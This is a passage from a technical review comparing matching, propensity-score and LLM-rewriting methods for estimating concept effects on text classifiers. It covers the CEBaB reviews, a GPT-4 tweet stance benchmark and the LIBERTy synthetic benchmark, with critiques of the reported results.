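Averaging over ten matches reduced the mean error of every method and helped the noisiest methods most. The error fell by 0.13 for propensity matching, 0.12 for random matching and 0.06 for the learned space. Ten random matches gave a lower error (0.54) than a single match from Approx (0.58). For explaining one review, reducing the noise therefore helped more than choosing the match carefully, at least when the careful method could use only one match.

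Averaging can't remove most of the error, however. Using ten random matches only reduced their Euclidean error from 0.89 to 0.72, whereas it would have fallen to 0.28 if the errors were purely independent noise. The extra error comes from consistent differences between the query and the pool of candidates.

Gat and colleagues tested how the number of matches in the learned space affects the error when explaining DistilBERT, using only changes with more than 250 candidates. For individual matches, the error rose steadily with distance. When they averaged the first K matches, the error fell until K reached about 20, then rose, returning to the level of a single match at K = 100. The simpler methods' errors also reached a minimum but rose more slowly afterward, because their first matches were not much better than their later ones.

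A good K therefore depends on how well the method ranks the candidates and how many of them are suitable. Gat and colleagues suggest choosing K separately for each query. With a text-based propensity score, distance is a weak indicator of match quality, so there is less reason to keep K small. But when K equals the number of candidates, propensity matching and random matching become the same method.

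### Tweets by invented writers

CEBaB covers a single task, so Gat and colleagues used GPT-4 to build a second benchmark for *stance detection*, in which a classifier decides whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral toward a subject. They took 4,000 tweets from a 2016 competition, with equal numbers about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton.

The concepts to explain were three traits of the writer: age (teenage, elderly or unknown), gender (female, male or unknown) and job (farmer, professor or unknown). For 70% of the tweets, Gat and colleagues picked two of the three traits, assigned values to them and had GPT-4 rewrite the tweet to fit. One tweet in the voice of a teenage girl begins "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". They left the other 30% unchanged, with all three traits unknown.

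The traits were deliberately assigned unevenly, so that they would correlate with stance. Of the original tweets assigned to farmers, 66% opposed their subject and 8% supported it, compared with 25% and 52% for professors. The traits also correlated with each other. Almost a third of the farmers were elderly, compared with about a sixth of the professors, and elderly writers mostly opposed their subject. A raw comparison of farmers with professors would therefore include some of the effect of age.

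For each of 500 test tweets, GPT-4 also wrote six counterfactual versions, one for each possible change of a trait, and these served as the correct answers. Gat and colleagues explained two classifiers. The first, DistilBERT, was fine-tuned on the original human labels, which strongly reflected the planted correlations. The second, RoBERTa, was trained on new labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 labeled 65% of the tweets neutral, compared with 26% in the original data, so the traits had much weaker effects on the second classifier.

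Matching was made harder by the requirement that every match come from a different subject. A tweet about abortion could match one about climate change but not another about abortion. This requirement tests whether a method can handle unfamiliar material, but it also prevents adjustment for subject. Such adjustment matters because 58% of the original climate tweets were supportive, compared with 18% of those about atheism. An analyst who could choose any candidate would want to match tweets on the same subject.

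The table gives the mean of the three error measures over both classifiers:

| Method | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, ChatGPT without examples | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Learned matching space | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Approx | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random match | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Propensity and random matching were practically tied, with an overall average of 0.66 each. For both classifiers, with one match and with ten, propensity matching had slightly lower Euclidean errors and norm differences than random matching, but slightly higher cosine errors. It was therefore slightly better at estimating the size of the effects and slightly worse at estimating their direction. Smaller estimates could produce this pattern, and lukewarm matches would make the estimates smaller, but Gat and colleagues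 don't report how large the estimates were.

The reported overall average error for Approx is 0.66, which would put it level with random matching. But the twelve errors listed for Approx average 0.62, the same as for the two embedding baselines, so 0.66 is probably a misprint. At 0.62, Approx beats propensity matching on the tweets as well as on the reviews.

The second benchmark provides less evidence than its size suggests. For the classifier with GPT-4 labels, every matching method had a cosine error of at least 0.80, where 1 means an unrelated direction. The true effects were so small that their direction was hard to detect, and even ChatGPT's rewrites had errors of 0.74 and 0.68. GPT-4 wrote both the tweets and the right answers, which may favor rewriting by a related model, as Gat and colleagues acknowledge. Like the review experiment, the comparison has no error bars.

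All of these results date from 2022 and 2023, so the language models that did the rewriting are several generations old. Newer models can probably be instructed to change one concept more reliably, which would widen the gap between rewriting and matching. They would not improve the propensity score, because a stronger concept predictor leaves even less overlap.

### Later comparisons

Later studies that used the restaurant reviews took Approx as the matching baseline. Gao and Chen's 2024 test of hidden concepts included it and left out propensity matching. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) also describes Approx as the baseline that had surprisingly performed best. The method in that paper changes the numerical representation of a review instead of looking for another review. With a linear classifier on CEBaB, its estimated average effects agreed well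 with the effects on human ratings, and the paper proposes it as a strong, simple baseline for future work.

In 2026, Toker and colleagues also tested Approx and a newer concept-based matching method, but no propensity score. Researchers seem to have dropped the text-based score after one poor result, without finding out why it failed. Neither Gao and Chen nor Toker and colleagues tried the covariate-based score, although CEBaB has everything required: labels for all four concepts, accurate concept predictors and human edits to check the answers against.

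## Experiments with texts generated from a known causal model

When people edit a text to make the waiter friendly, they may miss other ways in which the evening would have been different. Toker and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark LIBERTy, released in January 2026, by creating the whole process that produces the texts. Because they know how each text was produced, they can change one concept at the source and generate the text again.

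### From equations to texts

The process is a *structural causal model*, which is a causal graph with an equation for each concept. The equation calculates the concept's value from its direct causes and a random number, ε. One of the three datasets consists of job applicants' personal statements, and its equation for education is

Education = round(0.4 · (Race + Age + Gender) + ε)

Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and the program cuts off results outside that range. Race is coded from 0 to 3, age from 0 to 2, and gender as 0 for women and 1 for men. Toker and colleagues took general tendencies from US labor statistics but don't claim that the equations describe real applicants.

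GPT-4o turns the concept values into a text. Language models normally choose words partly at random, so two runs from the same values could produce unrelated stories. Toker and colleagues turned this randomness off, but that made the texts repetitive. To vary them, they also gave GPT-4o a *template* (an outline taken from a real document) and a *persona* (a few facts about the invented writer) for each text. Both count as background, like the random numbers.

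Producing a counterfactual text takes three steps:

1. Keep the random numbers, the persona and the template.
2. Set the target concept to its new value.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

For a white woman (race 2) in the middle age group (age 1) with ε = 0.1, education is 0.4 · (2 + 1 + 0) + 0.1 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If the applicant is a man, the result is 1.7, which rounds to 2, so the counterfactual statement describes a man with a master's degree. The higher degree can also raise the value for professional certificates from 0.40 to 0.55, in which case he also has a certificate. The difference in f's output between the two statements is the individual effect of gender, including its effects through the other attributes it changes.

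### The three datasets

| | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | interview with a nurse | patient's forum post | personal statement |
| Output of f | no, verbal or physical violence | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | not recommended, potential hire or recommended |
| Concepts | 7, such as gender and department | 7 symptoms, each absent, mild or strong | 8, such as education and race |
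| Average length | 351 words | 311 words | 313 words |
| Test pairs | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |

In the CV graph, age and education are confounders for work experience because they affect both experience and the recommendation. Certificates are a mediator because experience makes them more likely and they improve the recommendation. Gender affects the recommendation only through education.

In the disease graph, the disease causes all seven symptoms. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion can also cause a headache, but the other five symptoms affect only the text.

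### What a propensity score would look like here

Toker and colleagues tested five matching methods, and none of them matched on a propensity score. This is a pity, because the equations make it possible to calculate the true covariate-based score, which nobody can do for real reviews. The equation for work experience is

Experience = round(0.5 · Age + 0.3 · Education + ε)

The score for experience therefore depends only on the weighted sum of age and education. That sum is 0.5 for someone in the middle age group with a high school education and 0.6 for someone in the youngest group with a master's degree. Their scores are nearly equal, so a matching program could easily pair them. But education had the largest effect of any concept on four of the five explained models, so the pair would give a poor individual explanation, like the earlier pairs that mixed up food and ambiance.

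For gender, the score would do better than exact matching. Gender has no causes in the graph, so every applicant has a score of 0.5, and even random matching gives the correct average effect. Approx, the exact matching on predicted concepts from the CEBaB experiments, requires the match to have the same education. It therefore removes the path through which gender affects the recommendation, although LIBERTy's reference answer includes it. (Both points follow from the equations, and nobody seems to have tested them.)

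### ConVecs and the target concept

ConVecs is the method in the benchmark most similar to propensity matching, because it also matches on probabilities from concept predictors, joined into one vector. Toker and colleagues introduce it as matching on the "remaining" concepts, but both times they describe the vector, they say it contains the predictions for all concepts. Taken literally, this includes the target concept, and matching on that would again favor lukewarm texts.

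The pull should be much weaker than with a text-based score. Take eight concepts, as in the CV data, and a predictor that is certain about every concept of the query. These are the cosine similarities for four candidates:

| Candidate | Target concept clearly changed | Target concept ambiguous (0.6 new, 0.4 old) |
|---|---|---|
| agrees on the seven other concepts | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| differs on one other concept | 0.75 | 0.83 |

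When two candidates agree equally well on the other concepts, ConVecs selects the ambiguous text. But it ranks the clear text without a mismatch (0.88) above the ambiguous one with a mismatch (0.83). The target concept mostly affects the choice between candidates that are otherwise tied, whereas in text-based propensity matching it alone determines the match. Ambiguous texts should also be rare in LIBERTy, where a nurse may simply say "I'm male". Leaving the target concept out of the vector would remove the problem.

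### FT Match and the prognostic score

*FT Match* fine-tunes the language model DeBERTa to predict the outcome, such as the hiring recommendation, and then matches texts by the similarity of their embeddings in this model. Statisticians have a related method. Hansen (2008), in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*, proposed summarizing the covariates by how they relate to the outcome instead of the treatment. A *prognostic score* Ψ(C) is a summary of the covariates that satisfies

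Y(0) ⟂ C | Ψ(C)

Once the score is known, the covariates provide no further information about the untreated outcome. In common statistical models, the score is the expected untreated outcome, E[Y(0) | C].

The prognostic score fixes the problem in the earlier example, where a review with good food and bad ambiance had the same propensity score as one with bad food and good ambiance. Their prognostic scores are the values f would return with bad service, 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so a program that matches on these scores would not pair them.

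Aikens, Greaves and Baiocchi (2019), in *Using the Prognostic Score to Reduce Heterogeneity in Observational Studies*, describe two main drawbacks of the prognostic score. A score fitted to the same untreated people who later serve as matches tends to overfit, which biases the estimated effect. Analysts also can't check the score for the treated group, whose untreated outcomes are unknown. The paper suggests fitting the score to a separate set of untreated people who are left out of the comparison. To choose them, it finds two similar untreated people for each treated person and sets one aside at random, so the score is fitted to relevant cases without using up all the good matches.

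Hansen recommends matching on the prognostic and propensity scores together. Aikens and colleagues cite studies in which joint matching still worked when one of the two score models was wrong. For a text classifier, the prognostic score would have to come from f's outputs, so the analyst would need a new score and new matches for every model.

FT Match differs from a prognostic score because its embedding comes from the whole text, including the target concept, and so reflects the outcome the text already has. Suppose the query in the toy corpus has good food and bad service, with an output of 0.7. A candidate with good food and good service has an output of 0.9, and one with mediocre food (0.5) and good service has 0.65. Matching on the output picks the candidate with mediocre food and estimates the effect of good service as −0.05 instead of 0.20. A prognostic score would use the outputs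 the candidates would have with bad service, 0.7 and 0.45, and correctly pick the one with good food.

### Measuring the order of effects

LIBERTy uses the mean of CEBaB's three error measures and adds a score for order-faithfulness, the property from the theorem of Gat and colleagues. For one text and two possible changes, the score is the share of f's output classes for which

sign(true effect 1 − true effect 2) = sign(estimated effect 1 − estimated effect 2)

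For example, suppose that more education changes the probabilities of the three recommendations by (−0.30, 0.10, 0.20) and a certificate changes them by (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05). The differences between the two effects are (−0.20, 0.05, 0.15). If a method's estimates of the two effects differ by (−0.10, 0.15, −0.05), the signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Toker and colleagues average this score over texts and pairs of changes. Guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5.

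This score compares effects within a single text. A second version ranks concepts by their average effects, which is closer to the theorem and would also be a fairer test of a propensity score.

### Results

Toker and colleagues explained five models: fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5, plus Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The matching methods averaged three matches per query. The rewrites came from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

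| Method | Error | Order, single texts | Order, average effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa embeddings, not fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

FT Match was clearly better for single texts, but ConVecs did almost as well on average effects. Toker and colleagues also tested two methods that use a model's internal representation, and these did worse. LEACE, which they could apply only to the disease data, had an error of 0.65. ConceptSHAP scored about 0.4 for ranking average effects.

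FT Match's lead depended heavily on the explained model. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, compared with 0.34 for the next best method. For GPT-4o, the errors were 0.48 and 0.52, and for Llama the lead almost disappeared. FT Match is itself a fine-tuned DeBERTa, so it probably responds to the same features of a text as the explained DeBERTa.

FT Match's error for DeBERTa on the violence data was only 0.11, which is surprisingly good. Matching on an embedding trained for the outcome should push the estimated effect toward zero, as it seems to have done on CEBaB with the embeddings tuned on star ratings. Always answering "no effect" would give an error of about 0.6, judging by the published effect sizes and counting the undefined cosine distance as 1. Approx had an error of 0.34 with concept predictors that were 96% accurate.

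Toker and colleagues think that training on the outcome produces more meaningful neighborhoods. This is possible if the embedding keeps the concepts separate instead of merging them into one prediction. The error would also be this low if the program had mistakenly searched for texts similar to the counterfactual rather than the original. The paper describes a search from the original text, and nothing in it shows that this mistake occurred. But the result is unusual enough that someone should reproduce it with the public code before relying on FT Match.

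### Why rewriting fell behind

Rewriting beat every matching method on CEBaB, but came behind all five on LIBERTy. Most of the reversal is due to rewriting getting worse. ChatGPT's error on CEBaB was 0.32 without examples in the prompt, compared with 0.55 for Gemini on LIBERTy. Approx changed much less, from 0.49 with ten matches to 0.45 with three. (The two benchmarks have different numbers of output classes, so these comparisons are approximate.)

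Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were made. A language model can imitate the small human edits in CEBaB, but LIBERTy's reference texts follow equations that Gemini isn't given. If it changes an applicant's gender, it can't infer that this particular applicant would also have had a higher degree. The earlier tweet benchmark fits this explanation, since its reference texts were edits by GPT-4 and rewriting won there too.

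If this were the main reason, rewriting should do best when a change has no side effects. The disease data are a good test, because five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept. Yet rewriting did worst there, with an error of 0.67, compared with 0.47 on the violence data and 0.52 on the CVs. Based on the published effect sizes, answering "no effect" would have given an error of at most about 0.57 on the disease data. So rewriting the posts gave a larger error than leaving them unchanged, which missing side effects can hardly explain.

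Llama's order-faithfulness on the disease data was 0.10, far below what random guessing would give. Ties might account for part of this, because a rewrite that doesn't change the output gives an estimated effect of zero. The prompt might also have contributed. Toker and colleagues told Gemini to keep confounders fixed, and the confounder for most symptoms is the disease itself. If they used the same pattern for the disease prompt as for the CV prompt, they told Gemini to preserve the diagnosis while measuring how the diagnosis changed. Gemini might then have strengthened other symptoms to compensate. The paper includes the rewriting prompts only for the CVs, so the explanation based on the prompt is a guess.

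A comparison of four prompts on the CV data slightly supports the explanation. The prompt that told Gemini to change only the target concept had the highest error, 0.59. The prompt with the lowest error, 0.54, listed all the concepts and allowed Gemini to adjust those that depend on the target. (Toker and colleagues call this prompt "Fix All", which doesn't match its printed wording, and they name a different prompt as the best in their text.) But the improvement is small, and Approx had a lower error, 0.40, for the same three models.

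Which model wrote each text may also matter. GPT-4o wrote the reference texts and the texts available for matching, while Gemini wrote the rewrites. In a published pair of disease texts, both versions describe the mild headache as a "gentle but persistent discomfort". If GPT-4o often used this phrase for mild headaches, a fine-tuned classifier could have learned it, and a match would contain it while a rewrite probably wouldn't. This would favor matching, much as human edits favored rewriting on CEBaB. It can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting also did badly on the disease data for Llama and GPT-4o, which weren't trained on these texts.

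For GPT-4o on the CV data, however, rewriting had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for FT Match. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the ranking depends on how the reference texts were produced, but it does little to show that matching is generally better than rewriting.

### The limits of synthetic text

LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact with respect to a process that includes GPT-4o, and GPT-4o sometimes changes more than the concepts. In one published example, the only concept changed is an applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions opportunities to lead teams, which the original doesn't. Leadership isn't a concept in the graph, but a hiring model may well respond to it. If it does, the reference effect of socioeconomic background includes the effect of mentioning leadership, and a rewrite that changed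 only the background would count as wrong.

Llama's results on the violence data suggest that such incidental changes can make up most of a measured effect. The average size of the change in its output was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, from race to years in nursing. Seven different concepts are unlikely to matter equally, so much of the change probably came from GPT-4o writing the interview again. A method can't rank effects that are mostly noise, and the matching methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56 for order-faithfulness here, close to guessing.

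Thirteen annotators found it plausible that the paired texts came from the same person in two parallel worlds, giving an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. They could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values, but only 85% in the CVs. Where they could not identify a value, the concept changed in the equations but perhaps not in the text.

Synthetic texts also state their concepts more plainly than most people would. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues took their patient descriptions from LIBERTy, which may explain why their three language models agreed on the concepts in those descriptions but not in real movie reviews. Plain statements help methods like Approx, which need accurate concept predictions, but they worsen the overlap problem of the text-based propensity score.
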